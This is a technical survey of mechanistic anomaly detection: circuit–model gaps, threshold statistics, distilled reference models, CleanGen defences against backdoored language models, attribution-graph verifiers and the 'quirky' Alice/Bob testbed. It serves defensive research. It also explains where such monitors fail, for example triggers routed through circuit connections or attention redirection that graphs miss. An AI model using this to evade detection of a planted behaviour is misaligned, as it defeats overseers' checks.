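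The method assumes that the circuit suffices on normal inputs, so that a large gap means something outside the circuit acted. It also assumes that the anomalous route doesn't run along connections in C. If it did, the circuit would reproduce the anomaly and the gap would stay small. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* gives some reason to worry about this, because the whole trigger circuit in Gaperon-8B passes through a bottleneck at the last token position, which any circuit for predicting the next token also has to use. Finally, the corrupted inputs must not trigger the anomaly themselves. If x̃ also had a checkerboard in its corner, step 3 would copy the checkerboard's effect back in.

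### Three circuits on ordinary inputs

The most useful measurements come from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. The adversarial part is a search for ordinary inputs on which a circuit does worst, with no attacker involved. They tested circuits, not detectors, but the quantity they measured is the one in step 4. They took three circuits from earlier work, each for a task in which a small model completes a template:

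- Indirect object identification (IOI): after a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the school. Tom gave a bone to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Anna".
- Docstring: given a Python function and documentation that covers only some of its parameters, a four-layer model should name the next parameter.
- Greater-than: after "The siege lasted from the year 1650 to 16", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 50.

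For each task they paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, for a million pairs. They also tested matched pairs, in which the corrupted input differs from the clean one only in what the task depends on. In IOI, for example, the place and the object stay the same and only the names change. The table gives the KL divergence in nats.

| Task | Pairing | Mean | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Maximum |
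|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 1.70 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 1.45 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 0.93 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 1.04 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

A mean of 5.15 nats is very large. If the full model were certain of one name, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of about 0.6%. With arbitrary pairs, then, the IOI circuit is far from sufficient on typical inputs, so the detector's basic assumption fails even when there is no anomaly.

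The spread is a less reliable guide to the noise, because it mixes differences between clean inputs with differences between corrupted ones. A detector that averages over corrupted inputs would remove most of the variation they cause. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso don't report how much of the variance comes from each source. If half came from corrupted inputs, averaging would lower the standard deviation for IOI from 1.70 to about 1.2 without changing the mean.

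Inspecting the ten worst pairs in each task shows what drives the gap. In IOI, six of the ten involve a kiss or a necklace, and grouping all pairs by object confirmed that the circuit does especially badly on such objects in the extreme tail. The suggested explanation is that components outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but activate when the object is romantic. If so, the score would be working as designed even when it flagged a harmless sentence in which Justin gives Erica a kiss.

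Part of the gap, though, arose simply because the circuit was completing the corrupted sentence instead of the original. In eight of the ten pairs, its top answer was "them". The corrupted sentence usually describes two people going somewhere and a third person giving something away, so "them" is the natural way to finish it.

This is even clearer in the docstring task. Seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", which appears nowhere in the clean function. Some components outside the circuit evidently carry a lot of information about parameter names. In a detector, this corrupted input would raise every score, for trusted and new inputs alike, and hide smaller differences between them.

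The worst greater-than pairs combine a late year such as 1694 with a corrupted year ending in 01. Only five two-digit numbers are possible after 94, while 98 are possible after 01. If a model spread its probability evenly over the possible numbers, the divergence between the two distributions would be ln(98/5), or about 3 nats. For a year ending in 50, it would be ln(98/49), or about 0.7. Late years therefore score higher simply because fewer numbers can follow them. The greater-than circuit holds up best of the three, and its top answer agreed with the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

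Matching the pairs lowers the mean IOI score to 0.59, the score a circuit would get by giving about 55% probability to a name the full model is certain of. It lowers the mean greater-than score by a factor of about 26. The largest IOI score is still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the highest-scoring matched IOI pairs, the circuit names the giver where the model correctly names the recipient, and eight of these sentences involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring.

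Matched pairs have a serious drawback for a detector because they copy from x everything that the task doesn't need, which is where an attacker would put a trigger. If the name of the place were the trigger, every matched x̃ would contain it too, the components outside the circuit would behave as they do on x, and the gap would close. Arbitrary pairs avoid this but add much more noise. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prefer arbitrary pairs for a different reason. They point out that the published account of the IOI circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter.

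### How many trusted inputs a threshold needs

The 99th percentile of a batch of trusted scores only estimates the true 99th percentile. If the estimate is too low, more than 1% of normal inputs will be flagged. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a result that accounts for this error without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Their upper bound on the p-th percentile, with a safety margin ε, is the score at position (p + ε)n, rounded up, when n independent scores are sorted from low to high. The probability that this score is at least the true percentile equals the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability p is below that position.

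For the 99th percentile, a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, n is 1,049. The position is 0.995 × 1,049, rounded up to 1,044, so the threshold is the sixth-highest trusted score. On average, 10.5 of the 1,049 scores should come from the top 1% of the distribution. The sixth-highest score falls below the true 99th percentile only if five or fewer do, which happens about 5% of the time, consistent with 95% confidence.

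Raising the confidence to 99% increases n to 1,736, and bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 scores. Someone with little trusted data could instead use the highest trusted score as the threshold, which takes only 299 inputs for 95% confidence at the 99th percentile, since 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. But a single strange input with a high score in the trusted set would then set the threshold, and the detector would miss any anomaly that scored below it.

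The scores must be independent, but those of the million pairs aren't, because each clean input appears in a thousand pairs. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile at the same margin. A detector therefore needs about a thousand different trusted inputs, and using more corrupted inputs only makes each trusted input's score less noisy. With 100 corrupted inputs per score, setting the threshold takes about 105,000 runs of the circuit, and each new input takes another 100. The bound doesn't cover how many anomalies score above the threshold.

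### Model mistakes as a natural test

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits mostly don't make the same mistakes as the full model. GPT-2 small gets the IOI task wrong on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, where it prefers the giver's name to the recipient's. With the attention heads outside the circuit fixed at their average outputs (mean ablation), the published IOI circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Three circuits found by algorithms matched the model on at most 41.7% of its mistakes.

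A detector could flag every prompt on which the published circuit and the model choose different names. At these rates, it would flag about 750 of the 884 mistakes and about 500 of the 99,116 correct answers, so three in five flagged answers would be mistakes. With resample ablation, the circuit matches the model on 91.2% of correct answers and 40.6% of mistakes. The detector would then flag about 525 mistakes and 8,700 correct answers, so only 6% of flagged answers would be mistakes. At least for this circuit, what replaces the missing components determines whether the detector is decent or nearly useless.

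Zhang and colleagues also traced the mistakes the circuit had missed. They searched for attention heads to add back, each at a particular position in the sentence, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, where the full model made 225 mistakes, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. This is good evidence for the idea behind the score, because the gap on these prompts came from identifiable computation outside the circuit.

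One of the routes begins at the object word. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the enlarged circuit again gave the right name in 107 of the 137 mistakes it had newly reproduced. This fits the earlier suspicion that objects act through components the original circuit leaves out, though the effect may not depend on the objects' romantic associations.

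Mistakes are not attacks, and part of the difference in agreement between correct answers and mistakes arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, where a small disturbance can flip the choice. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its mistakes. Among correct answers with margins as small as those of the mistakes, agreement was 46.7%. In IOI, the difference between correct answers and mistakes remained after the same matching.

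### What else moves the score

Circuit researchers often divide the gap by a reference value to make inputs comparable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examine such ratios on single inputs. Their main example is subject–verb agreement, where "the book" takes a singular verb and "the books" a plural one. They measure how much the output shifts between the two versions, divide the circuit's shift by the full model's, and define unfaithfulness as this ratio's distance from 1. For one sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and around 80 with a larger circuit, although adding connections should lower it.

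They trace the extreme values mostly to division by a number near zero. If the model shifts its probabilities by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, even though the shifts differ by only 0.2. They call this variation largely benign, but it would be a problem for a detector, because the ratio flags inputs to which the model barely responds. Leaving out the division doesn't help much, since the plain difference tends to grow with the strength of the model's response.

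KL divergence has a similar weakness. It became unstable in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) when the model was almost certain of its answer, as GPT-2 small often is in IOI. *MechRL* (2026) divides the circuit's KL divergence by the divergence after cutting every connection. This should correct for the late years in the greater-than task, where any ablation does more damage, but it brings back the problem of small denominators.

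How one runs the circuit matters at least as much. In step 3, only the chosen connections carry their normal values. Many studies instead keep the normal values on every outgoing connection of any node that starts a chosen one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A detector built that way would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also leave open many unselected connections that an anomaly could use.

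Phrasing can also cause gaps. Wu and colleagues found that sentence templates for subject–verb agreement fall into two groups, and that GPT-2 small's circuits for one group share almost no connections with its circuits for the other. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, since a task can be phrased in endless ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues urge caution about comparing circuits this way. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different but worked on each other's inputs.

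The proper check is therefore to test a circuit found on one phrasing with another phrasing and measure the shortfall in faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this and finds that, with 200 prompts, resampling alone can make two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness differ by about 5.6 percentage points. If the shortfall on a new phrasing is much larger than that, anyone using the circuit for detection has to add the new phrasing to the trusted set and find a circuit for it.

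One way to make the circuit a better reference could be to train the model further until a behaviour concentrates in its circuit, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does. The median KL divergence between circuit and model is then 0.048 for IOI and 0.089 for docstring. However, the defender would have to deploy the retrained model, and false alarms depend on the tail of the divergence distribution, which the median doesn't describe.

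*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit whose output provably stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's for every input in a region, such as all small perturbations of a set of examples. A detector that flags an input only when the gap exceeds δ would raise no false alarms inside that region. Such regions suit images better than text because pixels can change slightly.

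### Replacing the circuit with another simpler model

Finding a circuit takes work, and the result covers one narrow task. Any simpler model that imitates M on trusted inputs can take the circuit's place in the comparison. The most direct way to get one is distillation, which trains a small model m to reproduce M's outputs on the trusted set. The score for x is then how much M(x) and m(x) differ.

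Image inspection already uses this idea. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a set-up in which a student network learns to reproduce the internal features of a fixed teacher network, and the anomaly score at each position in the image is the difference between their features. Some versions restrict the student's capacity so that it can imitate the teacher on normal images but not on others.

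Without such a restriction, the student may match the larger model even on anomalous inputs. *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a small network for the Large Hadron Collider that learned to reproduce a larger network's anomaly scores for particle collisions. On four kinds of hypothetical new-physics events that were absent from its training, it matched the larger network about as closely as on ordinary collisions. This was the goal, since the collider needs a fast copy, but a detector that relied on the gap between the two networks would have missed these events.

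*MAD Agenda* raises the opposite worry, that some functions have no useful simpler version. For example, a simplified version of a random decision tree can't predict the original tree's answers at all. For such functions, the gap between the circuit and the full model would be large on every input.

If the distilled model m is trustworthy and nearly as capable as M, the safe choice is to output m(x) every time and never run M. Comparing the two is worthwhile only if M's answers are better than m's, and then part of the gap is the improvement that people want from M. The threshold has to allow this improvement while stopping an attack, and the size of the gap alone doesn't distinguish them.

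*CleanGen* (2024) applies a version of this to backdoored language models. It runs a less capable reference model alongside the suspect one and, for each token the suspect model produces, divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's. If the ratio reaches a threshold α, it replaces the token with the reference model's choice. With α = 20, a token with probability 0.9 under the suspect model and 0.03 under the reference model has a ratio of 30 and is replaced. A token with probability above 0.05 under the reference model can never reach the threshold.

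*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) applied this defence, with α = 20, to a backdoored Llama 2. The success rates of all three attacks fell to zero, including one that had succeeded 90% of the time. The reference model had learned the same task from clean data, so the result doesn't extend to defenders who lack such a model. In an independent comparison, *CROW* (2024) found that backdoors that made the model refuse requests still succeeded up to 67% of the time under the same defence. The ratio may have caught fewer refusal tokens because an ordinary model also refuses some requests.

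These results come closest to directly testing a stand-in, and they are encouraging for attacks that change the output. But the reference model is a separate network, so the ratio reflects differences in the two models' outputs, not in how they compute them. An image of a real airplane with a checkerboard in the corner would get the same label from both networks, so it would not be flagged.

Transcoders provide a stand-in that stays closer to M's own computation. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input using a small number of active features. Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder produces a replacement model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates how well each transcoder fits its layer from how well the whole replacement model matches the original. It measures the second by KL divergence and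 by how often the two models agree on the most likely next token. Applied to a single input, this second comparison is the circuit–model score with the replacement model in place of the circuit. The match can be close. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time.

To trace a single input, researchers usually add an error term to each transcoder, equal to the difference between the layer's true output and the transcoder's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the resulting model behaves identically to the original, but only on that input. The gap between their outputs on that input is therefore zero whatever mechanism the original used, so any sign of an anomaly has to be in the error terms.

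*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) provides some evidence that such a gap would appear. Friedman and Song edited one fact at a time in Gemma 2-2B, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and analysed the edited model with transcoders trained on the unedited one. Their main measure is the replacement score, roughly the share of the influence on the output that travels through transcoder features instead of error terms. Over 20 edits, the median score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, including rephrased ones, and barely changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, fell by only 0.06. Friedman and Song treat the drop as a limitation because the transcoders no longer describe the model on prompts about the edited fact, but this pattern is what an anomaly detector would need.

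Friedman and Song had transcoders from before the change. A defender who receives a finished model does not, and would have to train transcoders on the suspect model itself. When Friedman and Song retrained theirs on the edited model's processing of general text, the replacement score did not recover, so transcoders trained only on ordinary text may still fail to capture a rare planted behaviour. But if the training text contained the trigger often enough, the transcoders could also learn the planted mechanism, and the error terms would shrink on the inputs the defender wants to catch.

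## Comparing the path a computation takes with its normal path

The KL gap between the circuit and the model would probably miss an image of a real airplane with a checkerboard in the corner, because its label is correct. A detector that compared the components carrying the computation with the usual ones might still catch the image, since the units that respond to the checkerboard would be active.

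Researchers have built detectors of this kind for image classifiers and for the written reasoning of language models. Most learned from examples of what they were meant to catch, but a defender doesn't have such examples when the second mechanism is unknown.

### Critical paths in image networks

A simple way to define a path is as a chain of units, one from each layer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, search for chains that separate normal images from anomalous ones. In a five-layer network, an image leaves only five numbers along such a path, the activation of each unit. (In a convolutional layer, which looks for the same pattern everywhere in the image, the number is the pattern's average activation.)

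The search runs separately for each class:

1. Pick one unit from each layer at random.
2. Run the class's training images through the network, record the activations along the path, and fit a boundary around them. The method for this, support vector domain description, finds the smallest sphere that contains nearly all the points, after a transformation that lets the boundary bend.
3. Score a mixed set of normal and anomalous images by where they fall relative to the boundary, with a threshold that 95% of the normal images pass. The path's quality is the share of anomalous images that fail.
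4. Swap one unit for another in the same layer, repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the change if the quality improves.
5. Stop after 5,000 swaps and store the path. Start again from new random units until the class has 21 paths.

The network assigns each new image a class, and the detector reads the activations along that class's 21 paths. Each path produces a score, which falls above or below that path's threshold. The final score is the median of the scores in the majority group, so if 15 of the 21 fall below their thresholds, it is the median of those 15. The detector flags the image if the final score is below the threshold for the class.

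The main test used adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network give the wrong label. While flagging 5% of normal images, the detector caught between 58.6% and 100% of the adversarial ones, depending on the attack and the network. The table gives the results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). FGSM alters the image in a single step, PGD does so in many small steps, and JSMA changes only a few pixels. CW and DeepFool search for the smallest change that flips the label.

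| Attack | Caught, paths chosen using all five attacks | Caught, paths chosen using FGSM only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| JSMA | 94.2% | 88.8% |
| CW | 85.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.7% | 30.6% |

The right-hand column is closer to what a defender would face, since a defender doesn't know in advance which attack is coming. On this network, paths chosen with FGSM generalise well to PGD and JSMA but not to CW and DeepFool, although Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly that they generalise well to other attacks. On a network for recognising house numbers, the paths chosen with FGSM caught only about 17% of the images from each of CW and DeepFool. Unfamiliar images were easier to detect. Paths chosen with images from one outside dataset caught at least 90.7% of the images from every outside dataset tested.

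The method may also have little to do with paths. An older method, effective paths, records the units and connections that contributed positively to the prediction for each class, then checks how similar a new image's path is. On a CIFAR-10 network, it caught 0.04% of fooling images, which are meaningless pictures evolved to get a confident label. But when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues drew one-unit-per-layer chains at random from the same class paths and fitted boundaries to the activations along them, they caught 100%. This suggests that fooling images activate the usual units at unusual strengths. The search also rewards only separation, so the chosen units need not influence one another, and the method is in effect an activation detector that reads a small, well-chosen set of units.

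Some earlier researchers learned a set of gates for each image, showing which channels its prediction depends on, and others used a similar method to detect backdoor triggers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues say both methods perform well. However, the same channel can matter a lot for one image and little for another, so it is hard to combine the gates into a single reference path for a class.

### FACADE, a plan without a test

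*FACADE* (Pai, Carranza and colleagues, 2023), a short workshop paper, was an early proposal to compare whole circuits in language models and other large networks. The method would first find clusters in a network's intermediate activations, called pseudoclasses, and then use automated circuit discovery to find the circuits that form these clusters and pass them on. Next, it would measure how each circuit changes a cluster's geometry, such as its radius or number of dimensions. It would then use these changes to build a probability distribution over circuits, in which a circuit with an unusual effect would be an outlier. The whole procedure would run for many values of λ, a parameter that sets how fine the clusters are.

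Pai and colleagues call this a "blue sky" approach and report no experiments with the detector. Nobody seems to have published a test since. The paper also doesn't explain precisely how to use outlier circuits to judge inputs, which is what a defender has to do. It says only that a simple threshold would do this when the network is in use.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether a computation's structure can reveal a problem. The researchers tried to tell correct reasoning steps from wrong ones by looking only at how the model computed them. They applied their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model that solves problems by writing out steps.

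1. Train a transcoder for each of the model's MLP layers and put it in the layer's place. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time.
2. At the last token of each step, build an attribution graph, which shows for one input which features influenced which others and the output. The tracing starts from the most probable next tokens and works backwards to the features and input tokens that contributed to them.
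3. Cut the graph down to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and compute a list of numbers that describe it.
4. Feed these numbers to a gradient-boosted classifier, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. The classifier predicts whether the step is wrong.

An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by its effect on the target, so a feature with activation 3 and effect 0.5 contributes 1.5. These contributions add up because the method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on this input. As a result, the graph shows what the attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did, and a trigger that worked by redirecting attention would show up only through its later effects.

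Some of the numbers in step 3 describe the graph as a whole, such as how many features were active and how certain the model was of its next token. Others describe the features themselves, including how strongly they were active, how much they influenced the output and which layers they were in. The rest describe how the nodes are connected. One is density, the share of possible edges that exist. A graph with four nodes has 12 possible directed edges, so with three edges its density is 0.25. Another is the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output.

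Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues needed reliably labelled steps to train the classifier, so they generated arithmetic and Boolean expressions with three to ten operators and had the model solve them. They kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths word problems, they relied on the larger model alone. They dropped everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a wrong one.

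For each measure, the table compares CRV with whichever of ten alternatives did best. The alternatives include the model's own confidence, the way its activations change from layer to layer, and probes trained on the same labels. The false positive rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best alternative | False positive rate, CRV | False positive rate, best alternative |
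|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% | 63% |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% | 88% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% | 86% |

CRV performs best on every test, and by a wide margin on arithmetic. But errors are so rare that even the arithmetic result would be hard to use. About 370 of the roughly 31,000 steps in the arithmetic test set are wrong. A threshold that catches 95% of them would flag roughly 350 wrong steps and 11,400 correct ones, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

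CRV is trained on labels, which gives it an advantage over most of the alternatives, since they need no training. But the two probes are also trained, and they scored only 0.54 on arithmetic, barely better than chance, so access to labels doesn't explain the difference. The choice of classifier doesn't explain it either, since plain logistic regression on the same graph features scored 0.895 on arithmetic and beat gradient boosting on the other two tasks.

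Removing the numbers that describe the wiring reduced the AUROC on arithmetic the least, from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the numbers on feature activations and influence reduced it to 0.883. As with critical paths, how strongly the components were active was more informative than how they were connected, although the influence scores do depend on the connections.

The results also depend on which token the graph is traced from. Tracing from the last token before a step, instead of the last token of the step itself, lowered the AUROC to 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean expressions, and left GSM8K unchanged at 0.703. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues suggest that the traces of a flawed computation are complete only once the step is finished. Another possibility is that part of the signal is the model's response to a mistake already written, since a graph traced from the end of a step explains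 the model's prediction of what comes next. The lower figures are the relevant ones for stopping a bad step before the model writes it.

### Why a detector for one kind of error misses another

A classifier trained on one task did poorly on the others. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
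| Boolean | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |
| Best alternative, no transfer | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |

Of the six transfers, only the one from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beat the best alternative. Two scored below 0.5, which means the patterns associated with errors in one task were slightly more common among correct steps in the other.

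Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues think that a task with a fixed procedure produces very similar graphs whenever the model carries it out correctly, so errors differ from them in a regular way. This would explain why arithmetic is the easiest case. In a word problem, the model can pick the wrong quantity, choose the wrong operation or miscalculate, and all three are labelled as errors. There is no reason to expect these errors to look alike, or to look like a misplaced bracket in a Boolean expression. A classifier trained on all three tasks almost matched the single-task classifier on arithmetic and slightly beat it on GSM8K, but did clearly worse on Boolean expressions. A classifier can evidently learn several kinds of error at once if it has seen examples of each.

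### Suppressing one feature

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested whether the graphs show what causes errors or only correlate with them, by changing what the graphs point to. They used the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly worked out 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98 instead of first adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, partly because a feature in the last layer that responds to multiplication was unusually active.

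The researchers reran the model up to the mistake and held that feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct. In a second case, −(5 + 4 × 9), the model had read the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. The multiplication signal seemed too weak, and strengthening a multiplication feature led the model to the right answer, −41.

These two cases, which the researchers present as a proof of concept, are good evidence that a graph can lead to a component that controls the mistake. Two cases are too few to show how often holding a flagged feature at zero would fix an error, or how often it would spoil a correct step.

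### Program code and retrieved documents

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later applied the approach to code, building a graph for each line that Gemma 2-2B writes and classifying the line as correct or faulty. The AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++, while no alternative method exceeded 0.591 in any language. Transfer between languages was again weak, even though the programming tasks were the same. For example, a classifier trained on Java scored 0.554 on Python, where the model's own confidence scored 0.513. He and colleagues call this robust generalisation, which seems to overstate the result.

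*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a language model receives documents that contain the answer and still gets it wrong. Using Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers built graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of three question-answering datasets. The nodes are tokens at each layer, which makes the graphs easier to read as a flow of evidence.

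Wrong answers had shorter chains from the evidence to the answer, fewer connections, and more influence concentrated in a single node. They also relied more on early layers and less on middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, than correct answers did. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model matching surface features of the documents before it has properly processed the question. Results for a second model, Qwen-3 8B, showed a similar pattern.

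They then trained a neural network to classify the graphs, using 250 correct and 250 wrong answers per dataset. On average across the datasets, the network was 11.53% more accurate than the model was when asked whether its own answer was right. This is a weak baseline because the model's self-assessment involves no training. A probe on the activations would have better tested whether the graph adds anything.

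More convincingly, Guo and colleagues used the diagnosis to change the model's behaviour. In the early layers, they strengthened attention between the words of the question and halved attention to the documents. In the later layers, they strengthened attention between the question and the answer being written. On 667 questions whose documents mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 correct answers.

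### A wrong answer is not an abnormal one

All these classifiers learn from labelled failures, which a defender with only a trusted set doesn't have. In the transfer results, a classifier trained on arithmetic mistakes scores 0.57 on mistakes in word problems, so there is little reason to expect it to catch a backdoor.

Error classifiers and mechanistic anomaly detectors also have different targets. A wrong step may come from the normal mechanism. When Llama multiplied 7 by 14, for example, the multiplication feature acted as it always does, but too early. Conversely, a backdoored model may reach a correct answer by an abnormal mechanism, and an error classifier should not flag that answer.

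The graphs could also be used without labelled errors, by computing the same numbers for a trusted set and flagging any input whose numbers lie far from it. None of these studies tested this, but their two-dimensional projections of the graph numbers suggest how it would work. In Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues' projection, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones, so a detector that measured distance from correct steps would miss most of these errors. The researchers describe them as near misses, and arguably an anomaly detector should not flag them. In He and colleagues' projection for code, correct lines instead formed a dense group inside the spread of faulty ones. Faulty code might therefore be easier to catch from normal examples alone, though two-dimensional projections are weak evidence for either prediction.

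The ratio of error influence to feature influence, defined by He and colleagues, may be the most promising graph measure for anomaly detection. If the edges leaving the transcoders' error terms have a total weight of 2 (ignoring signs) and those leaving the features have a total of 8, the ratio is 0.25. Friedman and Song's replacement score, which fell on prompts about edited facts, measures something similar. Using the ratio to detect anomalies requires transcoders and a trusted set to show what ratio is normal, but no examples of failure.

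### What the graphs cost

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues say CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods that use outputs or activations, and they don't propose it for live systems. A defender has to train transcoders once per model. The researchers trained theirs on 10 billion tokens of text, with four passes over the data on 32 high-end GPUs. CRV also needs a graph for every step of every answer. Each graph may include up to 4,096 features, which the researchers traced in batches of 16, so a single step can take about 256 backward passes through the model. Their three datasets together contain about 291,000 steps.

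This is manageable for research on smaller models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes building about 10,400 graphs for Gemma 2-2B with a single GPU, though making the graphs still took the most compute. Monitoring every answer from a widely used model that reasons for thousands of tokens would be much harder.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for tracing by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence. The method discards tokens the model was nearly certain of, then replaces each remaining one, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next prediction change. The tokens whose replacement changes these most go into the graph. This makes the graphs much smaller, but selecting the tokens requires many extra runs of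 the model. The detector also uses a different reference for "normal", the structure of the written reasoning. It compares this with the structure of the internal computation, and a large mismatch suggests that the model didn't reach its answer in the way it wrote down.

Image networks take less computation to analyze, but the work can still be slow. Extracting an effective path takes about 24 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, or two weeks for the 50,000 training images. The search for critical paths avoids this per-image work by looking at all the images of a class together, but a search of 5,000 swaps still took between 1.6 and 8.5 hours, depending on the network and dataset.

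A defender could save compute by tracing graphs only for inputs that a faster detector had already flagged, but any anomalies the faster detector missed would get through. The defender could also skip the graph and estimate each component's influence directly with attribution patching, which needs only a few passes through the model.

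## Activations and attributions: the tests on "quirky" language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared several signals, including attribution patching, on language models trained to answer the same questions in two different ways. The detectors learn what is normal from a trusted set and, unlike the error classifiers, are trained without labelled failures.

### Alice and Bob

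Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created the testbed. They wrote twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, each with the correct answers and a second set of answers that follow a faulty rule. They then fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to follow the faulty rule when the name is Bob. Some of Bob's rules are:

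- Hemisphere: is the city in the northern hemisphere? Bob says yes if its longitude is greater than 0, meaning that it lies east of Greenwich.
- Population: does the city have more than 30,000 people? Bob says yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries.
- Sentiment: is the review positive? Bob says yes if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones.
- NLI (natural language inference): does one sentence imply another or contradict it? Bob goes by whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never".
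- SciQ: is this the right answer to a science question? Bob says yes if the answer appears in the passage that comes with the question.
- Addition: is the sum correct? Bob says yes only if the first digit is one higher than it should be, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

Subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring use the same rule as addition. The later tests exclude two more tasks, on capitals and authors, because the models didn't properly learn to answer differently for Bob.

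Bob's hemisphere rule is often right. It gives the correct answer for Paris and Buenos Aires but the wrong one for New York and Sydney. For Paris, the model gives the same answer for both characters but should reach it in a different way for each.

The trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of a task, and the test set contains questions for both characters from the hardest quarter. Depending on the task, difficulty can be the size of the smaller number in a sum, how small a city is, or how badly other language models do on the question. This split imitates cases where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but need to know whether to trust it on hard ones.

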